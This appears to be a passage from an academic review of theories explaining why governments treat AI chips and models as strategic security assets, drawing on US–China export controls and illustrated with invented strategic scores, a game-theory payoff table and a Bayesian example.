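A government cannot restrict everything that might strengthen a rival. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula for deciding which goods and technologies deserve attention from the top of the state:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to consider it. For example, a chip company that sells to a foreign weapons laboratory keeps the revenue, but the sale makes the whole country less secure. Nationalization here means the extent to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because its benefits spread easily across borders.

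The formula multiplies its factors, so an asset that scores close to zero on any of them is not strategic, no matter how high its other scores are. Infantry platoons depend on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make or buy such a weapon, so it does not need the attention of national leaders. A new brewing method might give one company a lasting lead over its competitors, but it would do little for national power.

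Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics. In the cumulative logic, early producers build up advantages that newcomers struggle to match. For example, Chinese defence firms lagged behind the top makers of aircraft engines despite government support, because research costs are high and experience matters a lot. In the infrastructure logic, a technology improves so many other activities that no single company or military service captures all the gains. Germany had an early lead in radar, but its navy did not share its work with the air force, while Britain quickly made radar part of a national air defence system. In the dependency logic, a country relies on a few suppliers that an enemy could cut off. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates at the time of the First World War, and the British blockade kept them from reaching German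 explosives factories.

Chips fit all three logics. Few companies can afford to keep up with the most advanced production, better chips improve everything from computers to machine tools, and armed forces rely on a small group of factories. For AI in general, Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure logic the most important and think the dependency logic has received disproportionate attention. If they are right, a country gains most by spreading AI through its own economy and armed forces, and export controls do not help it do that.

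The formula is advice about what leaders should treat as strategic. It can explain real designations only if officials think in roughly the same way, and the evidence from US policy during the technological rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s is mixed. Consistent with the formula, the US government protected supercomputers more actively than steel, since experience with one generation of supercomputers helped companies build the next, while steelmaking methods spread easily. But in 1986 it treated the entire machine tool industry as strategic, including standard products that many countries made. One Commerce Department measure of high-tech trade even included scales and cash registers. Officials also overlooked the country's dependence on a single maker of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets until the company announced in 1988 that it was closing.

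### An AI chip and an open-weight model

The formula can show why a government might control a chip but not an AI model. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chip | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Closed model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Open-weight model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

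The three assets have equal scores for importance and externality, so they differ only in nationalization. A country that controls the supply of a leading chip can keep most of its benefits at home. A closed model scores a little lower because a spy can copy a file more easily than a chip factory. Anyone, including the rival, can download the open-weight model, so an export ban would achieve very little. Because the formula multiplies the scores, the chip has about nine times the strategic level of the open-weight model. If it added them, the totals would be 2.6 and 1.8, and the two assets would look fairly similar.

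In the same example, a closed model loses most of its strategic level on the day its developer publishes the weights, so a government that wants to control it has to act before then. The chip's strategic level could also fall. If Chinese factories learned to make equally good chips, its nationalization score might drop to 0.3 and its strategic level to 0.22, even though it was as powerful as ever. The case for export controls would then be much weaker.

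Real policy has sometimes followed this pattern. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered chips and closed models but not open-weight models. That exemption may have another explanation, however, since US export rules have long exempted most published information. Anyone who picks the scores after seeing the policy can also make the formula fit almost any decision. Testing the formula would require scoring a range of technologies before checking which ones the government controlled.

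### Why chips offer leverage

A technology can also be useful to a government because other countries cannot do without it. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that the global networks that carry money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from the traffic that passes through (the "panopticon effect"). They also argue that some states depend on the hubs far more than others, and that this imbalance lasts. They are responding to liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had expected economic networks to make countries depend on each other, so that coercion would hurt both sides.

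A state can use a hub on its territory only if it has domestic institutions that can compel the hub to cooperate. Farrell and Newman compare the messaging system that banks use for international transfers with the internet. The United States and its allies together could make the financial hubs hand over information and cut countries off. The United States could also make internet companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for forcing them to shut other states out. Economic size or military strength alone would not explain this difference.

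Advanced chips are not one of their two cases, but they seem to meet the same conditions. Edward Fishman writes in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and he puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent. Nvidia's share of the world's total AI compute is lower, partly because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture its best chips, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Bradford and colleagues note that its October 2022 controls left China with few other sources because they applied to US-made chip equipment anywhere in the world. BIS, with its existing lists, licences and penalties, is the domestic institution.

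CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) at the end of 2025, and China 4.6 million. More than half of China's total were chips that foreign suppliers had modified for the Chinese market, so China's supply depended on what Washington would let those suppliers sell. CSIS thinks national totals may matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to keep up with American laboratories, and judged that in the near term it probably could.

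Using a chokepoint can also hurt the country that controls it. US companies had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote, and they need large sales to pay for research. If they cannot sell to China, European and Japanese competitors may take their customers and use the money to catch up. The dependency logic favours a ban, but the cumulative logic favours selling as widely as possible. Washington therefore has a strong reason to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls.

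The target may also have a chokepoint of its own. China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. In 2025 it announced export controls on them that threatened to shut down the US car industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this pressure and China's refusal to buy American goods led the Trump administration to lower its tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions.

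In the capability account, leverage can also explain why governments withdraw restrictions. The United States probably suspended its rule on companies owned by listed firms because China had shown how much it could hurt the United States in return.

The same reasoning applies differently to closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can see what its customers ask for and can close their accounts, so a government with authority over the company could in principle use both the panopticon and the chokepoint effect. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't monitor or cut off people who run the model themselves, so the government can't use either effect on them through the company.

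### A game-theory model of chip restrictions

*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, models this leverage as a Stackelberg game, a type of model economists developed to describe markets in which one firm moves first and others respond. In the article, the United States moves first by choosing how severe its restrictions are, and China follows with its best response. Analysts solve such a game by working backwards, finding what the follower would do after each possible move and then picking the move that leaves the leader best off.

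A much simpler game with invented payoffs shows how this works. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned.

| US controls | If China keeps buying what it can | If China builds its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | US 4, China 10 | US 3, China 6 |
| Moderate | US 7, China 7 | US 4, China 5 |
| Severe | US 9, China 2 | US 5, China 4 |

China does best to keep buying under moderate controls or none, and to build its own chips under severe ones. The United States therefore gets 4 from no controls, 7 from moderate controls and 5 from severe ones, so it chooses moderate controls. It cannot get the 9 in the bottom row, because China would have no reason to keep buying under severe controls. If China needed so long to build an industry that severe controls were worth 8 to the United States instead of 5, the United States would choose severe controls, and China would get 4 instead of the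 10 it would get under free trade.

*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* reaches a conclusion closer to this second case. The United States uses its lead in semiconductors to force China into difficult trade-offs, and its policy has changed from containing China's rise to imposing steep costs on it. The article treats the severity of controls as continuous, which is more realistic than a choice between strict and lenient, and allows for uncertainty about the benefits. The result depends a good deal on allies. Washington needs enough influence over them to keep them from defecting, but too much pressure could trap them in policies against their interests.

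Much also depends on how quickly China can replace what it loses, which outsiders have misjudged before. In 2022 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced seven-nanometre chips with older equipment, which CSIS describes as well beyond what experts had thought possible. It also matters which country the model assumes moves first, since China did so in some of its rare-earth controls. Even a model with the right assumptions would show only that severe restrictions could serve US interests, not that officials adopted them for that reason.

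### Why some capable states are not treated as threats

Critics object that capability alone does not explain which states a government fears. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones. Similarly, Taiwan and the Netherlands are both ahead of China in parts of the chip industry that matter most for AI, but US officials regard them as partners.

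The usual realist reply comes from Stephen Walt, who argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats and not simply to power. In his balance-of-threat theory, the threat a state poses depends on its total resources, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. Walt used the theory to explain why so many countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though the resulting alliance was stronger than the Soviet one. The Soviet Union was closer to most of these countries, had large armies suited to invasion and seemed more likely to use them.

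Balance-of-threat theory helps explain why the United States has treated China differently from Japan. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated the production of gallium arsenide, a material used in the fast electronics of missile guidance and radar, and the Pentagon listed several militarily important technologies in which Japan led. US officials worried about depending on Japan and limited some Japanese imports, but they did not try to cut Japan off from advanced computing. Japan was an ally that relied on US protection and had no military ambitions comparable to China's. China has a large and growing military, and US forces might have to fight it over Taiwan.

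Supporters of the framing account can answer that Walt has conceded their main point. If a threat depends partly on how aggressive a state's intentions appear, then someone has to interpret those intentions and persuade others. Jervis says that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from their actual situation. Realists can reply that perceptions respond to evidence, such as new missiles or a border dispute, and that the other three elements in Walt's list depend less on perception. This defence is fair, but it makes the capability account less distinctive. A realist who explains a designation mainly by perceived intentions uses much the same evidence as a securitization theorist, including what officials said and why others believed them.

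Walt's theory is also difficult to apply to companies because it is about states. A natural extension is to treat a company as posing the same threat as its home government, particularly when outsiders cannot easily tell that government's civilian projects from its military ones. That would explain the Pentagon's listing of Alibaba and Australia's ban on DeepSeek, but not the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, an American company, as a supply-chain risk. Ding and Dafoe briefly suggest a "poisoned-chalice logic" for products that an adversary could tamper with before they reach the buyer, which is close to the legal idea of supply-chain risk. But this logic also assumes an adversary, and the Pentagon did not apply the label to OpenAI or Google, which make models of similar ability.

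## Accounts that stress uncertainty, domestic interests and administrative routine

Several scholars explain designations by what outsiders cannot find out about a rival's companies, who gains and loses at home from restrictions, and the daily work of the agencies that keep the lists. They don't rely mainly on what officials say or on how powerful a technology is.

### When outsiders cannot tell who will use a technology

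A government that lets a company sell chips abroad has to guess who will end up using them. Kot's Oxford thesis adds this uncertainty to defensive realism. Its central idea is dual-use distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell a state's civilian use of a technology from its military use. Governments that can tell the difference can allow sales to civilian buyers and refuse military ones, but a nervous government that can't will plan for the worst and restrict both. Low distinguishability also worsens the security dilemma, because a rival with peaceful plans has no convincing way to prove them.

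Earlier work traced the difficulty to the technology itself, since large AI models, for instance, move easily between civilian and military tasks. Kot objects that this cannot explain why the same technology worries the United States less in Taiwan than in China. Kot therefore also examines the economy of the country that holds the technology, including how far private firms must serve the state's aims and how closely civilian industry is tied to military industry. A government with a strong hold over private firms can make them hand over a chip, and armed forces that already buy from civilian suppliers can readily put it to use.

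Kot argues that China under Xi Jinping has become harder to interpret in both respects. A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. State bodies have acquired "golden shares", symbolic stakes of 1 percent, in subsidiaries of large technology companies. The stake in Douyin, the main Chinese arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, allowed China's internet regulator to name a board member who can reportedly veto decisions about content. Xi's government also made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2016. This policy, which his predecessor Hu Jintao proposed in 2007, uses civilian companies, money and research to modernize the armed forces.

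Private companies sell to the Chinese military, but their number is easily overstated. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, studied 343 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020 and identified 273 suppliers, about 61 percent of them private technology companies. But official Chinese sources say that fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian firms took part in military development and production in 2016. Kot's argument requires only that a small minority of firms work with the military, because an American exporter cannot easily tell which ones do, so suspicion falls on the others too.

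Kot tests the idea by process tracing on one case, US export controls on China since the founding of the People's Republic. If the idea is right, the controls should tighten when Americans come to see Chinese firms as more obedient to the state, or civilian industry as more entangled with the military. Kot uses mostly English-language sources because the question is what Americans believed.

The history broadly fits this account. From the Korean War until 1971, the United States embargoed nearly all trade with China, assuming that anything China bought would help its army. In the 1980s Washington wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and even provided torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, so it had little reason to separate civilian buyers from military ones. The distinction became important after 1989, when the United States stopped arms sales because of the Tiananmen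 Square massacre but its companies still wanted to sell computers and electronics. A 2007 rule set out the resulting policy of approving exports for civilian use and generally denying those that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to Chinese military capabilities. By one estimate, 97.9 percent of US exports of controlled dual-use technology to China in 2020 took place without a licence.

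By then, US officials had begun to add Chinese names to the Entity List much faster. Kot collected the government's published reasons for the listings and used an OpenAI language model to sort them into categories, checking by hand where the model was unsure or where a second run gave a different answer. The count for China starts on May 18, 2019, just before Huawei's listing, and ends on March 28, 2025:

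| Reason for listing | May 2019 | March 2025 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military end-use in China | 132 | 712 | 580 | 66% |
| Diversion to Russia | 2 | 132 | 130 | 15% |
| Diversion elsewhere | 48 | 139 | 91 | 10% |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 | 76 | 9% |

The government's reasons mention military-civil fusion by name for 175 of the Chinese entries.

Listing firms one at a time is easy to evade, because the people behind a listed firm can set up a new one under another name. Kot thinks US officials stopped trying to sort Chinese buyers in October 2022, when new chip controls restricted the whole country. An update a year later explicitly cited military-civil fusion. But two export control specialists whom Kot quotes, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, thought Washington now saw China's ability to make advanced chips as a danger "regardless of any particular application,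 end user, or end use". If they are right, officials no longer needed to know who the users were, and the capability account explains the rule at least as well.

The Entity List counts also do not show that worry about hidden military use grew faster than general hostility towards China. Military end-use accounted for about 73 percent of the entries in these four categories in May 2019 and about 67 percent in March 2025. The big change was in the total number of listings.

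Kot acknowledges a version of this problem. A general sense that China is a threat might lead officials both to tighten controls and to assume that every Chinese firm works for the army. Something like this happened after the Korean War, when deep animosity left Americans unwilling to distinguish civilian from military. The best test would compare two equally hostile periods, one of which made China's economy easier for outsiders to understand, but such a pair may not exist. Kot also treats distinguishability as a perception, which makes it hard to separate from the perception of threat. The thesis covers only the United States and China, and it leaves out how China sees the United States.

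Krige and Daniels (2023), two historians of export controls, call China's strategy a "mirror image of established US industrial policy". Tai Ming Cheung, whose work Kot cites, finds that the United States is ahead of China in the scale and maturity of its links between technology and defence. Yet US allies do not restrict American technology for that reason. Such links seem to alarm only governments that already distrust each other, a point Kot largely accepts.

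Within those limits, the thesis explains why a government might restrict an ordinary company that has never sold anything to an army, which a simple measure of capability cannot explain. The thesis would be weakened if controls loosened while China's economy stayed just as opaque, and this has arguably happened. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* observes that governments now negotiate export controls as part of trade deals. Besides pausing its rule on companies owned by listed firms, the United States has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese companies, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a briefing on geopolitics and business. A defender of the thesis could reply that approving individual buyers is a return to sorting them, but nothing suggests that US officials had become better at it.

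### Who gains and who loses at home

Kot mostly treats the United States as a single decision-maker, but Americans have argued over technology exports to China for decades, and the balance between the sides has shifted several times. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Meijer (2016) reconstructed these arguments from 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables, and identified three coalitions.

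The Control Hawks want tight restrictions to keep military technology from China. Alter (2025) notes in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time* that Meijer places them mainly in Congress, with allies at think tanks and among current and former Pentagon staff. The Pro-Trade camp consists of businesses that want access to the Chinese market and the officials who support them. By the 1990s, a larger coalition that Meijer calls Run Faster had absorbed this camp. It also included officials and analysts who thought that strict controls made the United States less secure.

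Kastner (2016), reviewing the book in *The China Quarterly*, sets out the coalition's reasoning. American companies no longer dominated many technologies, and foreign competitors faced fewer restrictions on selling to China. A US ban therefore cost American companies sales without necessarily depriving China of much. The US military was also relying more on commercial technology, so weaker companies would eventually mean a weaker military. The coalition concluded that American companies should be allowed to earn money from sales to China and stay ahead, even if China learned something from what it bought. The premise about foreign competition has held up well. The United States accounted for only 28 percent of the world's research and development in 2017, according to CNAS's *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions* (2020).

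The Run Faster coalition makes it hard to describe the debate as a conflict between security and profit. Alter objects even to the label "Pro-Trade", because it suggests anyone who opposes controls cares more about money than safety. During the Cold War, supporters of détente thought freer trade with the Soviet bloc was the better security policy.

Domestic coalitions can explain policy changes that were not responses to China's actions. The departments of Commerce, State and Defense were unusually united when Robert Gates, as defence secretary, publicly supported looser controls. Alter thinks Gates's support made it much harder for the hawks in Congress to resist reform. Under a different defence secretary, the policy might have been different even if China had behaved the same way.

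Meijer concluded that the United States could no longer contain China's military technology as it had contained the Soviet Union's, and that a growing number of people in Washington had moved beyond the idea of a trade-off between security and commerce. Within a few years, policy had turned sharply towards restriction. Kot attributes the turn to the growing influence of the Control Hawks, but this leaves open why they gained influence. They may have won because China had become stronger, which the capability account would largely explain, or because they told a more convincing story, as the framing account would hold. Alter suggests instead that the hawks had never gone away and the reform period was the exception.

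The coalitions also depend on how the researcher groups people. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) divides the US foreign policy elite into those who want continued engagement with China, those who want to use strategic technologies as weapons and those who favour selective decoupling. A researcher who redefines the groups after every policy change can explain any outcome, so the account is convincing only if the researcher identifies the groups in advance.

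Companies have a stake in how officials see a technology. A chipmaker loses sales when export controls tighten. An AI developer may gain if the rivalry with China brings it public money, government contracts or lighter regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google responded to a US government request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

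*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) quotes both submissions and argues that companies and politicians use the race with China to portray safety rules as a national disadvantage. Two months after the submissions, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without the ban. It did not become law.

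The companies' statements to officials who were preparing AI policy are on record, but what the companies hoped to gain has to be inferred. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) notes that leading AI companies and their investors used to talk about benefits for all humanity and gradually came to talk about beating China. The essay attributes this shift to a wish to avoid regulation, gain an advantage over domestic competitors or profit from geopolitical conflict. These motives are plausible, but Werner does not cite internal documents that show them. The essay also finds in the early writings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic a "deep conviction" that AI is a winner-take-all game. People who believed that would warn about China even if they had nothing to gain.

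Abiri writes about deregulation, and evidence that a company talked officials out of a safety rule does not show that companies also influence security designations, such as the addition of a rival to the Entity List. To show that a company shaped a designation, a researcher would need evidence such as a draft that officials changed at the company's request. Kot calls the evidence for corporate influence on this kind of policy "anecdotal" and says nobody has tested it systematically.

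Companies that invite security officials in may also regret it. Werner notes that when the US government took over much of American physics for the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, many physicists had to conform or leave. In 2026 the government used security powers against Anthropic twice, which is hard to explain if AI companies control the security agenda.

Domestic interests matter in China too, although its political system makes them harder to study. Matt Sheehan, whose work Kot summarizes, traces Chinese AI regulations to a mix of people inside and outside the party-state rather than to orders from the top.

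The domestic account best explains exemptions and reversals, where a rule's details suit a particular party. For example, the permission to sell H200 chips suits Nvidia. It might also have been a concession to China, since President Trump confirmed it again around his May 2026 summit with Xi, although Scowcroft reports that the US trade representative said chip controls were not a major topic there. The account would be less convincing if controls stayed the same when power passed from one coalition to another, or if companies regularly argued for restrictions that cost them money.

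### Lists, licences and screening

The Paris School, a group of researchers associated with the political scientist Didier Bigo, studies the people who do routine administrative work more than leaders and lobbyists. They argue that security comes mostly from ordinary bureaucratic decisions, technical systems and professional habits, and that the Copenhagen School is wrong to look for a successful speech. They draw on Michel Foucault's work on policing as a way of governing and on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Bigo argues that the public agencies and private companies that manage danger compete to define which dangers matter.

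This approach fits export control well. Officials research foreign companies, decide on licence applications and check where goods have gone. Exporters' own staff compare customers' names with government lists. These include BIS's Entity List, its Unverified List of parties whose good faith it could not confirm, and its Military End User List of parties that might pass technology to armed forces. None of these officials or employees has to claim that the country's survival is at stake.

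Administrative routine can lead to new decisions as well as carry out old ones, because one listing can provide the grounds for the next. After the Commerce Department listed Huawei in 2019, supplying Huawei became a reason to list other companies. Kot cites diversion to Huawei as one reason for listing the chipmaker SMIC and the memory-chip maker YMTC. Officials in several countries also continued for years to cite a 2012 report in which the House intelligence committee complained that Huawei had not given clear answers about its ties to the Chinese government and military. China has since built similar lists, including a Watch List much like the US Unverified List.

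The Entity List committee's voting rules also tend to lengthen the list, because they make it easier to add a name than to remove one. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries, is a Cold War precedent. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes from CoCom's history that control regimes expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect.

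On this view, Kot's counts partly measure the work of US officials. A firm is added to the Entity List only after someone has gathered facts about it. A team told to look for military ties will find more of them each year even if the firms themselves have not changed, particularly in an economy where many firms have had state investment. Readers cannot tell from the counts whether this has happened, because the counts leave out the firms that officials investigated and cleared.

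Agencies can also maintain controls without knowing whether they work. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) describes how the CIA struggled to measure what the Soviet Union gained from Western technology. In 1979, an Office of Technology Assessment study found that most observers thought the technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much. In 1986, the CIA estimated that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. It mainly blamed Soviet management and judged that export controls were only "possibly" a cause. The controls continued, as the Paris School would expect, although a cautious government might also keep a policy that was only possibly working.

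Administrative routine can loosen restrictions as well as add to them. CoCom's exceptions procedure was originally meant for hardship cases, but according to Alter, members later used it to develop their export markets, which helped weaken the system in the 1970s and 1980s. CoCom also greatly loosened its controls on China between 1985 and 1987 and shortened its control lists before it closed in 1994.

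The evidence since 2025 is mixed. In February 2026, while Washington was easing some controls to improve relations with Beijing, BIS reached a $252 million settlement with the US equipment maker Applied Materials over unlicensed exports to China, which Scowcroft calls the second-largest in the bureau's history. Officials evidently kept enforcing existing rules regardless of what their leaders were negotiating. But the rule on companies owned by listed firms, which closed a loophole in an existing list, was the kind of measure that routine tends to produce, and political leaders suspended it under pressure from China.

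The Paris School also does not easily explain sudden changes. It can explain why the Entity List kept growing, and perhaps why officials grew tired of chasing one renamed company after another. It explains less clearly why they switched to controls on a whole country in October 2022. The account would be much weaker if records showed that senior politicians chose the targets and told the agencies to find reasons afterwards.

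Because almost every designation passes through some office, supporters of the administrative routine explanation have to show that a different procedure would have led to a different result. One way would be to compare how often names are removed from the Entity List, where removal requires a unanimous vote, with how often they are removed from lists without that rule.

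## Where the accounts disagree and how to test them

Most designations fit several explanations. When a government stops exports of a powerful new chip to a country it has just described as a danger, the chip's abilities, the description of the country, and the probable gain to some domestic firm could each explain the decision. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to look at questions where their predictions differ.

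### Five disagreements

| Question | Framing | Capability | Distinguishability | Domestic interests | Administrative routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do controls change? | When officials describe the danger differently | When the technology or the rival's alternatives change | When the rival's firms seem more or less tied to its army | When a different coalition gains influence | Slowly, mostly by adding to existing lists |
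| Can ability alone make an AI model a security matter? | No, someone must present it as a threat | Yes, if a rival could gain from it | No, it depends on who might be using it | No, some group must want the restriction | Only if it fits an office's existing rules |
| Whose acceptance do officials need? | The audience that can let them act or stop them | Few people's, beyond allies with rival suppliers | Mainly officials who assess foreign buyers | Affected industries and their political backers | Almost nobody's outside the agency |
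| Do governments facing the same technology decide alike? | Often not, since politics and institutions differ | Yes, if their strategic positions are similar | Yes, if they trust the other country equally | No, if their industries differ | No, if their existing laws differ |
| Does the label feed the rivalry? | Yes, it invites a label in return | Little, since the rivalry came first | Yes, if it pushes the rival's firms closer to the state | Yes, if it helps hawks on the other side | Yes, if each side copies the other's lists |

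Some of these predictions extend the accounts to questions that their supporters have hardly discussed, especially on AI models.

The accounts differ most clearly over the timing of rule changes. A chip already on the market does not get faster, so when a government changes the rules for it, something else must have changed. That could be the leadership, how officials talk about the danger, the state of trade talks, or the rival's ability to make a substitute. The last of these fits the capability account.

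For AI models, the two main accounts differ on what happens when a test reveals a dangerous capability but no senior official speaks about it publicly. According to the capability account, the government will restrict the model anyway once it learns of the result. According to the framing account, the result will remain an engineering problem until someone with authority presents it as a threat. Comparing how a government treats two equally capable models would be a good test. If it restricted one and ignored the other, capability could not be the only reason.

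The framing account is most open to disproof in its prediction that officials cannot keep a designation in force if the enabling audience, the group whose consent lets them act, refuses to accept it. If a court or legislature refused and the designation survived, either the researcher picked the wrong audience or the case is evidence against the account. Naming the audience beforehand makes it harder to dismiss such evidence by claiming that the audience was the wrong one.

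Capability theorists expect governments with similar rivals, protectors and foreign suppliers to make similar decisions about a product. China and the United States differ in these respects, so different decisions by the two are only weak evidence for the framing account. Different decisions by two US allies that buy the same product and distrust its home country equally would be much stronger evidence.

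The accounts disagree about whether labelling a technology a threat worsens the rivalry. Kot discusses Amir Lupovici's work on what Eric Van Rythoven calls the "securitization dilemma". A government that treats a rival's civilian technology as a threat can win support at home, but the rival may do the same in return and leave both less secure. Realists accept that restrictions provoke retaliation, but they would attribute it mostly to the lost goods rather than the label. A researcher could compare the retaliation that follows harsh restrictions explained in ordinary commercial terms with the retaliation that follows mild ones announced as a defence against an enemy.

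### Why the evidence is hard to read

Capability and alarm often rise together. A new generation of AI models can do more damage and gives officials more to warn about, so new controls that soon follow fit both accounts. Capability may even lead to controls through alarm, if engineers find something dangerous, officials describe it to legislators and the legislators act. Each account would then describe part of the same process. Kot cites James Fearon and Alexander Wendt, who see no fundamental opposition between rational-choice theories and theories about ideas, since ideas can shape the interests that states then pursue rationally.

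Kot uses the strictness of US export controls as a stand-in for how threatened officials felt by China's technology. This can work for studying what made them feel threatened, but it cannot show whether the feeling caused the controls, because the same records would measure both. A test of the framing account needs separate evidence of alarm, such as speeches or internal memos that predate the controls.

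Officials may also have unstated reasons. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend treating testimony as "source S stated X" and asking how likely the source would be to say X under each explanation. In their example, a president's adviser says that a pension reform passed because the president appealed to the public. The adviser would probably say so if it were true, but might well say it even if the president's chief of staff had bribed legislators. Similarly, an official might cite military use to justify a chip control whatever the real motive. An awkward admission, such as that the government wanted something to trade away in negotiations, is much more informative.

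Some of the best evidence is secret. An intelligence agency that knows a foreign army uses a particular chip may keep quiet to protect its source, so a lack of public proof is only weak evidence that the danger is exaggerated. But a government with a poor case can also use secrecy to conceal that. Officials choose what to declassify and have an obvious reason to start with whatever supports their decision, and researchers may wait decades for the rest.

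The accounts should also be tested against technologies that governments never designated as security threats. Studies of securitization mostly leave out failed claims. Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, traces this habit to the Copenhagen School's *Security*, whose stated interest was "mainly in successful instances". Perhaps most security claims fail, but nobody has systematic data. In one failed case, people in Britain voiced security concerns when an ageing Russian fleet sailed down the English Channel in October 2016, but very little came of them despite heavy press coverage.

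The capability account has the same weakness. Restricted chips are powerful, but so are many products that no government has restricted, so a study that covers only restricted products will make capability look like the deciding factor.

The framing account has also had few rigorous tests. Baele and Jalea (2023), in *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, reviewed 171 articles published in 15 leading journals between 1995 and 2020. Only 82 had empirical content, 48 of those had a clearly identifiable method, and 13 fully explained and justified it. The sample leaves out books and most specialist journals, which probably contain more case studies, but Baele and Jalea doubt that this fully explains the low numbers.

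### Tracing decisions and comparing cases

Process tracing can distinguish between causes that otherwise look the same. If a technical assessment recommended a control months before any politician mentioned the chip, that would favour the capability account. If politicians first promised to act and then asked engineers for a threshold that would catch the products they had in mind, the framing and domestic accounts would be more plausible. Successive drafts of a rule are especially useful because they can show who asked for each change and when.

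The method suits securitization theory better than some of the theory's supporters admit. Guzzini (2011), in *Securitization as a causal mechanism*, argues that research using the theory relies on causal mechanisms in practice, even though the Copenhagen School often left its explanatory claims implicit. But a mechanism can be hard to date. An issue may gain its security status through "a very prolonged and gradual process", as the *Securitization Forum* on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva points out, so there may be no single moment of acceptance to find.

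Researchers also must watch for sources that repeat one another. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant whose story matches an earlier newspaper article. The informant may have read the article, in which case the two sources together provide little more evidence than one. The same problem arises when several newspapers report an export control from a single official briefing.

Tracing one decision cannot show what happens when similar conditions produce no designation, so researchers also need to compare cases. Ideally the cases differ in only one important respect, as when one government faces two equally capable products or two similar governments face the same product. Whatever the cases share cannot by itself explain why their outcomes differ. Real cases always differ in other ways too, so researchers still have to trace each decision to see which difference mattered.

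Most products that no government has designated as security threats are useless for testing these accounts. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to use only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. The absence of bicycle bells from a control list for AI technology proves nothing, because no government would have considered listing them. A useful negative case would involve a product with a plausible military use, a wary government and a legal power that officials could have applied.

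Comparing Chinese AI developers is a good way to test these accounts. In Kot's 2025 table of major Chinese technology companies, Zhipu is on the US Entity List but DeepSeek, ByteDance and Baidu are not, although all four had built large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An explanation of Zhipu's listing is incomplete if it applies equally well to the other three.

### An example with invented numbers

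Fairfield and Charman recommend weighing such evidence with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs. For two competing explanations, A and B:

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is right ÷ chance if B is right)

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher starts out thinking the framing and capability accounts are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A government then relaxes a control on a chip that has not changed. The researcher thinks this had a 60 percent chance if the framing account is right and a 20 percent chance if the capability account is right. The relaxation is three times as likely under the framing account, so the odds become 3 to 1 in that account's favor, which is a 75 percent chance that it is right.

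This calculation assumes that only the chip matters to the capability account. Its supporters can reply that a control loses much of its value once the rival can make equally good chips. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that the rival could already make them. Suppose also that, under the capability account, there was a 60 percent chance that the government would relax the control if the rival could make them and a 20 percent chance if it could not. The overall chance of relaxation under that account is then 40 percent, and the evidence is only 1.5 times as likely under the framing account.

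| What the capability account considers | Chance of relaxation if framing is right | Chance if capability is right | Ratio | Framing account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chip | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| The rival's progress too, not yet known | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| The rival's progress too, and it has succeeded | 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% |
| The rival's progress too, and it has not succeeded | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |

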